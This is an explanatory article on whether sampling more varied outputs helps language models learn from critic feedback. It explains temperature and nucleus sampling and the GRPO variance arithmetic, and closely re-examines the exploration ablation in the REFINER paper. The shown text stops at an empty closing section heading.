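# Exploration when training a language model on a critic's feedback: does sampling more varied outputs help it learn?

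## How a language model learns from a critic, and what output variance means

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it by adjusting its weights further so that its answers become more correct or more useful. One common way to fine-tune a model is to have a critic judge its outputs and to make the better outputs more likely. The critic may be a second model, a rule that checks the final answer, or a person. The model being trained is called the generator.

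The generator gets feedback only on the outputs it samples. If it always gives the same wrong answer, a critic that only marks answers right or wrong always returns the same mark, and the generator has nothing better to imitate. Many training methods therefore make the generator sample outputs it would not usually give, which researchers call exploration. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator on a critic's written comments. It describes the aim of its exploration step as "increasing the output variance", so that the generator gets a wide range of feedback.

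### One training round

Suppose a prompt is "A baker makes 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left?" A training round begins when the training program gives this prompt to the generator, which samples several complete outputs, called rollouts. If it samples four, three might contain the equation 24 + 9 = 33 and one might contain 24 − 9 = 15. The critic judges each rollout, and the program changes the generator's weights slightly to make 24 − 9 more likely and 24 + 9 less likely. The next round uses other prompts and the updated generator.

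Rounds are larger in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained its generator on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampled 64 outputs for each, and updated the generator once after each sampling stage.

The critic can judge 24 + 9 = 33 in several ways. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct answer, 15, returns 0. A person who sees the output next to 24 − 9 = 15 reports that they prefer the subtraction. A critic that writes feedback might return "The operator in #0 is incorrect", a template from REFINER in which #0 stands for the first equation.

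These judgments differ in how much they narrow down the possible repairs. The 0 would fit any mistake. The preference ranks two outputs but gives no reason. The critique locates the error, which leaves only three of the four basic operations to try. Paul and colleagues preferred critiques partly because a single score is a sparse signal, and partly because it is hard to define a score that captures different kinds of reasoning error.

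But some critiques contain no more information than a numerical score. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of critique: a bare statement that the solution is incorrect, the same statement with the right answer attached, and a step-by-step evaluation of the solution. The bare statement is equivalent to a score of 0, while the second kind also includes the right answer, which a score can't convey.

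The form of the feedback also determines how training uses it. A score can be used directly in the weight update. With preferences, developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of several responses to a prompt, then use that model to score new outputs. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work from 2022. A critique goes into the prompt, and the generator writes a refinement. Paul and colleagues train the generator to produce the correct equation when it sees the problem, a wrong equation and the critique. Zhang and colleagues score the refinements and train the generator on both the refinements and its first attempts.

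### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

How much the four rollouts differ depends on the generator's probabilities and on the decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing a token from those probabilities. Suppose that after "24" the generator gives the incorrect plus sign a probability of 0.8 and the correct minus sign 0.2.

Temperature (T) changes the shape of the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become their square roots, 0.894 and 0.447, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature below 1 instead increases the likelier token's probability. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that 1/T is undefined at T = 0, so software that offers this setting usually takes the likeliest token.

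Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps a number of tokens that depends on the distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. The procedure rescales the probabilities inside this set and samples from them. With p = 0.5, the plus sign's probability reaches the threshold by itself, so it is the only token kept, and the generator writes 24 + 9 in every rollout.

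| Setting | Plus sign | Minus sign | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Top-k with k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus with p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus with p = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Temperature and top-p interact. With p = 0.7, only the plus sign can be sampled at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 before applying the top-p cutoff lowers the plus sign's probability to 0.67, which is below p, so the minus sign can be sampled too.

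Truncation is useful because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up often. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2, a 2019 model, produced incoherent text, and they blamed this unreliable tail of unlikely tokens. A high temperature gives the tail more weight, so it can bring in nonsense as well as the neglected minus sign.

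The last column of the table gives the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability. With two possible tokens, it is highest, at 1 bit, when each has a probability of 0.5. Researchers often average entropy over the token positions in an output and track it during training, because it tends to fall, sometimes until the generator gives nearly the same output each time (entropy collapse).

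### From scores to an update

The simplest rule for learning from scores is the policy gradient. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives output y to prompt x, and r(y) for the critic's score. The direction in which to move the weights is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big(r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big)$$

where J is the expected score and the average runs over outputs that the generator itself samples. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make y more likely. The rule, then, is to sample an output and push the weights towards repeating it, in proportion to its score. Nobody can compute the average over all possible outputs, so training estimates it from a few rollouts.

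Such estimates are very noisy, and subtracting a reference value from the score steadies them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected score and uses the prediction as the reference. (Papers on PPO call this network a critic, in a different sense of the word: it predicts scores and judges no outputs.) Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the group's mean score:

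$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

In the baker's group, the scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the correct rollout gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides these weights by the group's standard deviation and adds terms that limit how far an update can move the generator. Zhang and colleagues leave out the division because they think it causes bias.

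*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that every token in a rollout gets the same weight. The filler words in the correct solution therefore gain as much credit as its minus sign. The paper also shows that if all the rollouts in a group have the same score, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from the prompt. This happens whether the four answers are all wrong or all right. In GRPO, a rollout's weight depends on how its score compares with the others in its group, which is why, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often sample far more outputs per prompt with GRPO than with PPO.

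### Three things called variance

"More variance" can mean three different things in this literature, and only two of them are desirable.

Output variance is how much the outputs for one prompt differ from one another. Entropy is a rough measure of it, but a generator can raise its entropy by alternating between "15 rolls are left" and "15 rolls remain" without varying the arithmetic.

Reward spread is how much the critic's scores differ among those outputs. If each score is either 0 or 1 and the generator is right with probability q, the variance of the scores is q(1 − q). *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports that the GRPO update is largest at q = 0.5, where this variance peaks. For the baker's problem, the variance is 0.16 at temperature 1, 0.22 at temperature 2, and zero under nucleus sampling with p = 0.5.

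Output variance and reward spread often rise together, but not always. The equations 24 + 9, 24 × 9, 9 − 24 and 24 ÷ 9 are all different, but they all score 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them. The answers 24 − 9 = 15 and 24 − 9 = 14 differ by only one token, but their rewards differ as much as possible. A critic that names errors would point out the wrong operator in 24 × 9 and the wrong order of numbers in 9 − 24. A generator that learns from critiques can therefore learn from varied wrong answers, whereas one that learns from scores needs at least one answer to score differently.

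Gradient noise is how much the estimate ĝ would change if the generator sampled new rollouts from the same prompts. *SocialRL* (2026) measures it by the trace of the gradient's covariance matrix, which is the variance summed over all the weights, and compares it with the squared length of the true gradient to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

We can see the difference in a generator with a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of writing the minus sign. Suppose we subtract the true expected score, 0.2, from each score. A correct rollout then contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the estimate, and a wrong one contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The average contribution is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, which is the true gradient and also happens to equal the reward spread. But the standard deviation of a single contribution is 0.24, so the noise in an estimate from one rollout is larger than the true gradient.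 Averaging 16 rollouts reduces the noise to 0.06 without changing the true gradient.

Zhou and colleagues proved the general version for GRPO, showing that for a fixed prompt, the leading part of the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/G. But when the total number of rollouts is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, which increases the error from the choice of prompts, so an intermediate group size is best. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and found that each gradient moved the weights in only about two effective directions, even with groups of eight, where seven were possible. Larger groups still made learning faster, so in that setting at least, the extra samples seem to have helped by making the estimate steadier rather than by adding new directions.

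Exploration is meant to raise output variance and reward spread, but it can also add gradient noise, which hinders learning. The policy-gradient formula assumes that the rollouts come from the generator's own distribution. If the program samples at temperature 2 but trains the generator for temperature 1, it has to weight each token by its probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability at temperature 2, here 0.6 for the minus sign and 1.2 for the plus sign. This is harmless for one token, but over a hundred such tokens the ratios multiply, the average squared weight grows from 1.08 to roughly 2,200, and a handful of rollouts dominate the gradient estimate. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *The Model Knows Another Way*, where they sample with a strategy hint in the prompt but train the generator to work without it. They weight each output by the ratio of its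 probabilities under the two prompts and clip that ratio to keep it within bounds.

### What a fair test needs

*DeepSeekMath* divides training methods into a source of data, a reward function and an algorithm that turns rewards into weights on outputs. Exploration belongs to the source of data. In the paper, training improved the generator's accuracy under majority voting but not its pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that their "naive nucleus sampling" was a cause. An experiment to test whether wider sampling helps should therefore change how the generator samples and keep the critic, the algorithm and the number of samples the same.

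If a method samples more widely and also replaces a right-or-wrong check with written critiques, it makes the generator's outputs more varied and also gives the generator better information. We can't tell from the total gain alone which of the two caused it.

The sampling budget matters just as much. At temperature 1, a group of four rollouts on the baker's problem contains both a right and a wrong answer 59% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 increases this to 79%, while doubling the group to eight at temperature 1 increases it to 83%. If a method explores and also draws twice as many samples, its whole gain could come from the extra samples. The count has to include everything the generator wrote, including refinements and discarded rollouts. Some methods discard groups with identical scores and sample replacements, but, as *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) points out, removing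 a group afterwards does not recover the rollouts already used on it.

Cui and colleagues ran one comparison that comes close to this standard. They took problems on which every rollout in the first group was wrong and used the same additional budget for more ordinary sampling, the generator's dominant strategy, or the best alternative strategy. Switching strategy solved substantially more problems, although choosing the best alternative somewhat overstates the benefit of switching. Their full training method solved 26% of the initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for a GRPO baseline with the same model, data and rollout budget (an average of 22 rollouts per prompt). That gap is harder to attribute to exploration, because the method also forms its groups differently and adds a term to the training objective.

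The baseline also needs tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control that should be tuned with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and warns that many apparent improvements shrink or vanish once the baseline is tuned this way.

The random seed can also change which method scores higher. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares plain GRPO with a variant that redistributes credit among correct solutions, using three training runs with different seeds. On competition mathematics, the main run favoured the variant by 1.0 point at pass@1, but the other two favoured plain GRPO by 0.1 and 0.5 points. At pass@256, the variant led in all three runs, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The main run alone would have suggested a gain in single-answer accuracy that the other seeds do not support. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports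 a more consistent result for an entropy-based exploration method, whose average accuracy exceeded GRPO's by 1.9 to 2.4 points in each of three paired runs at two model sizes.

Chance also affects the finished model's test scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each with different sampling seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in pass@1. The 2024 AIME, a common benchmark, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature at evaluation moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Most claimed gains from exploration are smaller than these swings, so a two-point gain from a single evaluation on such a small benchmark is very weak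 evidence.

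## The exploration step in REFINER and what it added

Paul and colleagues released REFINER as a preprint in 2023 and published it in March 2024 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. The system is tiny by current standards. Its smaller generator is a version of T5, an open language model from Google, with 220 million parameters (adjustable weights), and all the training ran on a single graphics processor. Its scores are of historical interest only, but Paul and colleagues gave an explicit reason for sampling several outputs and also trained a version without that step.

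The generator writes an intermediate step before its answer, and the critic comments on that step. Paul and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In math word problems, the intermediate step is an equation. In a synthetic reasoning task, the generator gets a fact and five artificial rules and writes the inferences that lead to a conclusion. In the third task, the generator reads a short story about an immoral action, writes the moral norm that the action violates, and then writes a moral alternative.

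REFINER tests exploration only on the math problems. The generator was trained on 3,138 problems from the MAWPS dataset and tested on 1,000 problems from SVAMP, a harder dataset. Placeholders such as number0 and number1 replace the numbers in each problem, so the generator only has to choose the right placeholders and operators, and a program does the arithmetic. An equation counts as correct only if it matches the reference equation exactly.

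### The critic and its training data

The critic can report only a few types of error, which Paul and colleagues defined separately for each task.

| Task | Type of error | Feedback template |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | Incorrect number | The (position) number in (equation) is incorrect. |
| Math word problems | Incorrect operator | The operator in (equation) is incorrect. |
| Math word problems | Missing operator | An operator is missing. |
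| Synthetic reasoning | Logically invalid rule | The (name) operator makes inference rule (number) invalid. |
| Synthetic reasoning | Missing link | Missing link between the fact and the rules. |
| Synthetic reasoning | Missing implicit knowledge | The implicit knowledge is missing. |
| Moral stories | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Moral stories | Semantic misalignment | Semantically misaligned: (text snippet) |

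Training such a critic requires wrong equations paired with accurate feedback. Paul and colleagues made these pairs with a rule-based program that omits, replaces or adds a token in a correct equation. The program records each change, so nobody has to label the errors by hand. For example, if it changes a minus sign to a plus sign in the first equation, the feedback is "The operator in #0 is incorrect". Paul and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write about 80,000 wrong steps across the three tasks, but they trained the critic in their main experiments on the program's edits.

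The critic is a second 220-million-parameter T5 model. It reads a problem and an equation, and learns to output the matching feedback, or "No hint" if the equation is correct.

This trained critic plays no part in training the generator. During training, the program compares what the generator wrote with the correct equation, so its feedback is always accurate. Paul and colleagues call this the oracle critic. Any improvement from exploration in REFINER therefore occurred with error-free feedback. The trained critic takes over at inference (when the finished generator answers new problems), because the correct equation is unavailable then.

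### One training round

Training starts with a warm-up on 10% of the data, about 314 math problems, in which the generator simply learns to produce the correct equations. Paul and colleagues consider the warm-up essential because an untrained generator has so many possible outputs that it would mostly write random ones, and feedback on those would be of little use.

After the warm-up, the generator samples several equations for each problem using nucleus sampling with p = 0.5. Suppose the baker makes 24 rolls, sells 9 in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and the question is how many remain. The correct solution has two equations, #0 = number0 − number1 and #1 = #0 − number2, which give 9. The generator might sample these three hypotheses:

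| Sampled equations | With the numbers filled in | Feedback from the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| #0 = number0 + number1; #1 = #0 − number2 | 24 + 9 − 6 = 27 | The operator in #0 is incorrect. |
| #0 = number0 − number1; #1 = #0 + number2 | 24 − 9 + 6 = 21 | The operator in #1 is incorrect. |
| #0 = number0 − number1; #1 = #0 − number1 | 24 − 9 − 9 = 6 | The second number in #1 is incorrect. |

The oracle could report a different error for each of the three hypotheses, but REFINER gives feedback on only one, picked at random. If that is 24 − 9 + 6, the program builds a new input from the problem, the chosen equations and the feedback "The operator in #1 is incorrect." The generator then learns to write the correct equations from this input. It also samples its next hypotheses from the input, and the cycle repeats.

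In the algorithm that Paul and colleagues give, the loss for one problem is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\,(z\mid x,\;z'_{t-1},\;f_{t-1})$$

where x is the problem, z is the correct equation, z′ is the hypothesis chosen in the previous iteration, and f is the feedback on it. They set T to 3. In the first iteration there is no earlier hypothesis, so that term of the loss trains the generator's first attempt, as in ordinary supervised learning. The other two terms train it to repair an equation.

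The sampled equations enter this loss only as input. The target is always the reference equation, so the generator is never trained to imitate the samples. Exploration in REFINER only supplies mistakes for the generator to learn to correct, whereas GRPO depends on exploration to find an answer that scores better than the usual one. Because REFINER's training data already contains the best answer, a gain from exploration here would not show that exploration can discover correct answers.

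The range of feedback is also limited. For a solution with two equations, the templates allow seven messages, of which four are about numbers, two about operators and one about a missing operator. Across 3,138 problems, the generator would probably receive nearly all of them even without exploration. Exploration can still add different feedback on the same problem, so that the generator learns, for example, that 24 + 9 − 6 and 24 − 9 + 6 need different repairs.

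### How widely p = 0.5 samples

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 explores cautiously, because it always picks the most likely token when that token's probability is at least 0.5. It allows more variety than greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but less than sampling from the full distribution.

In the baker's problem, suppose the generator gives the first operator a probability of 0.45 for plus, 0.40 for minus and 0.15 for everything else. Neither sign reaches the 0.5 threshold alone, so the nucleus contains both, and the generator writes plus 53% of the time and minus 47%. Now suppose it has written 24 − 9 and has a 0.4 probability of stopping and a 0.6 probability of adding a second equation. Adding an equation passes the threshold alone, so the generator always continues. It never samples the solution that ignores the afternoon's sales, and so never receives the message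 "An operator is missing" for this problem. Sampling from the full distribution would produce that mistake 40% of the time at this point.

Sampling at p = 0.5 also produces no variation in a choice between two options, since one of them always has at least half the probability. It can vary only when there are at least three plausible options and none is dominant. This may matter for the choice of numbers, since many short problems offer only two candidates. Paul and colleagues found that incorrect numbers were the most common type of math error in the 100 development examples they checked.

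Training probably reduces the variation further. Paul and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data). As the generator learns the training problems, more of its tokens should pass the 0.5 threshold, until it produces the same equation for a problem every time. If so, most of the exploration happens early, when the generator has been trained only on the warm-up data and its probabilities are still spread across several tokens.

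### Picking one of several samples

Generating several hypotheses at once seems to be what makes the outputs more varied. But if the program draws k independent samples and keeps one at random, the number of samples makes no difference. Write π(z) for the probability that a single sample is the equation z. The probability that the program ends up with z is

$$P(\text{chosen}=z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,P(z_i=z)=\pi(z)$$

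Each of the k samples has a 1/k chance of being chosen and equals z with probability π(z), so summing over the k samples gives z a probability of π(z). Drawing three hypotheses and keeping one at random therefore gives the same distribution as drawing one, but generation takes three times as much computation.

The number of samples would matter if the program removed duplicates before choosing. Suppose the generator writes 24 + 9 − 6 with probability 0.5, 24 − 9 + 6 with 0.3 and 24 − 9 − 9 with 0.2:

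| Procedure | 24 + 9 − 6 | 24 − 9 + 6 | 24 − 9 − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Three samples, keep one at random | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Three samples, remove duplicates, keep one | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Ten samples, remove duplicates, keep one | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Removing duplicates would bring the three mistakes close to equal shares with ten samples, but would change little with three. However, neither the description of the exploration step nor the algorithm mentions removing duplicates. The number of hypotheses would also matter if all of them received feedback, but REFINER uses only one per iteration.

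If the step works as described, any benefit must come from sampling randomly rather than from sampling several hypotheses. A problem can go through three iterations in each of 20 epochs, giving up to 60 chosen hypotheses, of which 40 enter the loss. Random sampling lets these hypotheses differ, but some would differ even under greedy decoding because the generator's weights change between epochs and its inputs change between iterations.

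### The ablation

Paul and colleagues ran an ablation on the 220-million-parameter system, removing its components one after another to find out how much each contributed. The table gives the percentage of SVAMP equations that were correct.

| How the generator trained | Trained critic at inference | No critic at inference |
|---|---|---|
| With a critic and exploration | 47.2 | 39.8 |
| With a critic but no exploration | Not reported | 37.4 |
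| Without a critic | Not reported | 34.1 |

The full system beat the ordinary fine-tuned model by 13.1 points. Removing the critic at inference eliminated 7.4 of those points, removing exploration eliminated another 2.4, and removing the critic from training eliminated the last 3.3.

The table supports a gain of 2.4 points from exploration, less than a fifth of the total, because the two models that differ only in exploration scored 39.8 and 37.4. Paul and colleagues instead write in the preprint that the exploration step improves performance by 3.3 points over the baseline, and they take this as support for their reasoning about output variance. But 3.3 is the difference between 37.4 and 34.1, the scores of two models that did not use exploration, so it measures the effect of training with a critic alone.

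A difference of 2.4 points is 24 problems out of 1,000. Paul and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds but did not report the spread for the ablation. If two models disagree on 200 of the 1,000 problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of test problems alone. Averaging over seeds reduces this somewhat, and retraining with a new seed adds its own variation. The gain could well be real, but the published numbers do not rule out chance.

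It is also unclear where the model without exploration got its wrong equations, which it must have had because it still received feedback during training. It may have used greedy decoding, in which case the 2.4 points measure the benefit of random sampling over always taking the generator's most likely output. Or it may have learned from the artificially damaged equations made for the critic. The comparison would then be between the generator's own mistakes and artificial ones, and even a real gain would be little evidence that more varied outputs help.

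The commands that Paul and colleagues released with their code don't settle this. They start from Flan-T5, a different version of T5, and run for 10 epochs with four turns of feedback, but the paper specifies up to 20 epochs and three iterations. The main training command sets neither p nor the number of hypotheses, and running it as given would not reproduce the ablation.

### What remains unmeasured

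Paul and colleagues' explanation is that exploration makes the outputs more varied, and that more varied outputs bring more varied feedback. They measured neither effect, but could have checked both by counting the distinct equations and distinct feedback messages per problem. Without those counts, even a reliable 2.4-point gain could have another cause. For example, sampling might stop the generator from fitting the same few inputs too closely over many epochs, which would help whether or not the feedback became more varied.

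REFINER also reports results only for p = 0.5. If the gain comes from variety, it should grow as p rises, at least until the equations turn into nonsense. Results for several values of p would test this much better than a comparison of exploration with no exploration, and would show whether 0.5 was too low.

The empty cell in the ablation table matters most for judging REFINER in practice, because the full system has a critic at inference and both models in the exploration comparison worked without one. Exploration could help more in the full system, where the generator could use the repair skills it had practised. It could also help less, since the critic might catch the same mistakes that exploration had taught the generator to avoid.

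The 2.4 points are also harder to interpret because the test used no critic. Without feedback, the generator writes only a first attempt, and the loss term that trains first attempts is the same with or without exploration because it contains no sampled equation. Any gain must therefore be indirect, because learning to repair a wider range of equations changes the same weights that produce the first attempt. This is plausible, and something similar may explain why training with a critic but no exploration was 3.3 points better than training without a critic. But that comparison is also confounded, because REFINER computes three loss terms for each problem in an epoch, so its generator gets more training than one that sees each problem once.

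Other results in the paper show that a critic can help, but none of the comparisons removes exploration alone, so they provide little evidence about its effect. With a 770-million-parameter generator, REFINER raised accuracy on SVAMP equations from 46.7 to 53.8. On synthetic reasoning, the proportion of correct inference rules rose from 90.6 to 93.5, and human judges rated 69 of 100 generated moral norms as relevant, compared with 49 for the baseline. GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1 to 67.3 on SVAMP equations when the trained critic commented on its output. Exploration during training can't have contributed to that gain, because GPT-3.5's weights didn't change.

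The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of exploration either, because PPO differs from REFINER in both its training algorithm and its feedback. PPO also learns from outputs that the generator samples, and with the smaller generator it scored 31.5, below the 34.1 of plain fine-tuning. Its feedback was BLEU, a score that measures word overlap with the reference. BLEU is poorly suited to checking arithmetic, since 24 + 9 and 24 − 9 differ only in the operator.

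### Training and testing with a noisy critic

Paul and colleagues also tested what happens when the feedback is wrong. They randomly replaced some of the oracle's messages with random ones. They call the probability of replacement the noise level, and they varied it first during training and then at inference.

Training was fairly tolerant of noisy feedback. Generators trained with less than 50% noise were not statistically different from one trained on perfect feedback. Above 75%, the generator learned to ignore the critic, so using the oracle instead of the trained critic at inference made no difference.

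These runs bear on the argument for exploration, although Paul and colleagues did not design them to test it. Random messages make feedback more varied, because the same wrong equation can get a different comment each time it appears. If varied feedback were useful in itself, some noise might have improved the generator, but Paul and colleagues report no improvement. This is weak evidence, because noise also removes correct information, and that loss could cancel out any benefit from the variety. Still, the result fits the view that varied feedback helps only when the variation reflects real differences between the outputs.

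At inference, the generator was much more sensitive to noise in the feedback. Oracle feedback with 25% noise gave worse results than the trained critic's feedback, and with more than 50% noise the critic significantly hurt the results. Paul and colleagues explain that the generator had learned from a perfect critic to follow whatever feedback it received. If the critic marks a correct equation as wrong, such a generator is likely to change it.

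Perfect feedback from an oracle at inference raised the smaller system's accuracy from 47.2 to 66.0. Part of that increase comes from the number of attempts, as the oracle could comment up to three times and the trained critic only once. The oracle's feedback is also based on the correct equation and signals when to stop, so a generator repeatedly told that its operator is wrong can work through the four basic operations by elimination. The 66.0 is best read as a ceiling for this setup. Even so, the 18.8-point gain is far larger than the 2.4 points from exploration, which suggests that a more accurate critic would have helped REFINER more than wider sampling.

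A manual review of 100 math problems found two reasons repairs failed. Sometimes the feedback was right but the generator still wrote a wrong equation. In other cases the critic's feedback was incomplete or wrong, particularly when an equation contained several mistakes. Exploration during training could not fix the second problem, because the critic learned only from artificially damaged equations, never from the generator's own samples. Later methods connect the critic and generator more closely. For example, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains the critic on the refinements its critiques lead to.

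## Why varied outputs can carry more to learn from

Paul and colleagues argued that more varied outputs bring more varied feedback, but they didn't measure the variety of either. When the feedback is a score, we can work out from the update rule how much the rollouts in a group must differ before the generator learns anything. For critiques, we can estimate how many different mistakes a few samples are likely to contain.

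### Groups in which every score is the same

GRPO weights each rollout by its score minus the group's mean, so a group whose scores are all the same gives no update, however different the rollouts are. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because the differences from the mean are still zero. *ThinkPrior* (2026), which predicts how hard a prompt is before the generator has tried it, calls these "silent groups".

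For right-or-wrong scores, let q again be the generator's success rate on the prompt, so that the variance of a score is q(1 − q). A group of G rollouts produces an update only if it is mixed, with at least one right and one wrong answer. All G answers are right with probability q^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − q)^G, so

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-q^{G}-(1-q)^{G}$$

| Success rate q | Variance q(1 − q) | Mixed, 4 rollouts | Mixed, 8 rollouts | Mixed, 16 rollouts |
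|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

If the generator solves a problem once in twenty attempts, about four in five groups of four rollouts contain only wrong answers and give no training signal. Drawing 16 rollouts instead raises the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, to 56%. Sampling differently could also help if it produced right answers more often. If wider sampling raised the success rate q from 0.05 to 0.15, groups of four would be mixed 48% of the time, nearly as often as groups of 16 at the old rate.

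The formula gives the same value at 0.05 and 0.95, but exploration is more useful at 0.05. When the generator almost always solves a problem, wider sampling increases the spread by causing failures. If q drops from 0.95 to 0.70, the chance that a group of four contains both right and wrong answers rises from 0.19 to 0.75, but the generator would rarely make many of the new mistakes at its ordinary settings. When it almost never solves a problem, the extra spread comes from right answers it can imitate.

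### How much the spread limits learning

A mixed group guarantees some update, though not a useful one. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, relate the size of the improvement to the variance. For a small step in the direction of the gradient, the expected score rises roughly in proportion to the squared length of that gradient. When the algorithm subtracts the expected score, as in the simple form of GRPO, that length has a limit:

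$$\|\nabla J\|^2\le q(1-q)\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the policy gradient. Foster and colleagues derive similar limits for PPO under extra assumptions. They call q(1 − q) the learnability of a question, but it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is guessing whether a freshly flipped coin shows heads or tails. The generator is right half the time, so the variance is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. The true gradient is zero, yet most groups would still contain both right and wrong answers and push the weights in a random direction.

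*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on how far the optimal policy is from the initial one, and this bound is also proportional to q(1 − q).

How much the spread matters depends on how the algorithm scales the weights. Foster and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, removes the link between the variance and the expected squared gradient. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible GRPO gradient still grows with the standard deviation of the scores. Both results hold because, after the division, the average squared weight is the same in every mixed group, but the average absolute weight is larger when the group is evenly split. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) divides by the mean absolute deviation instead, so that a problem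 with a single success counts as much as an evenly split one.

| Divisor | Average absolute weight, 1 of 16 correct | Average absolute weight, 8 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a divisor, a group split evenly between successes and failures carries about four times the weight of a group with one success. If the divisor is the mean absolute deviation, a group's weight depends only on whether it contains both successes and failures. A method that increases the spread of rewards within a group should therefore help more under some versions of GRPO than under others.

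### Counting the different mistakes

A critic that names errors can give useful feedback on a group in which every answer is wrong. What matters then is how many different errors the group contains. If each wrong output contains one error, and that error is of type j with probability e_j, the expected number of different types among n outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{types})=\sum_j\big(1-(1-e_j)^n\big)$$

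Suppose that in the two-equation version of the baker's problem, 90% of the generator's wrong solutions have the wrong first operator, 5% have the wrong second operator and 5% use a wrong number. Four wrong solutions would then contain 1.4 types of error on average, so the critic would mostly repeat the same feedback. If wider sampling changed the shares to 50%, 25% and 25%, four wrong solutions would contain an average of 2.3 types. At its ordinary settings, the generator would need about 21 wrong solutions to reach that average.

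Covering more types of error leaves fewer examples of the common one. Four ordinary samples contain the common error 3.6 times on average, and four of the wider samples contain it only twice, so half the critiques would deal with errors that account for a tenth of the generator's ordinary mistakes. The wider samples are better if the third and fourth copies of the same message add little, which seems likely for a message as short as "The operator in #0 is incorrect", but worse if the generator needs many examples to learn the repair. The generator would also get more feedback on the rare errors without exploration, but later, once it stops choosing the wrong first operator and they make up most of its remaining mistakes.

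The count also holds only if the critic can tell the types apart and each one needs a different fix. Critiques can also shorten the search for a correct answer, a separate advantage that the count leaves out.

### Where the argument stops

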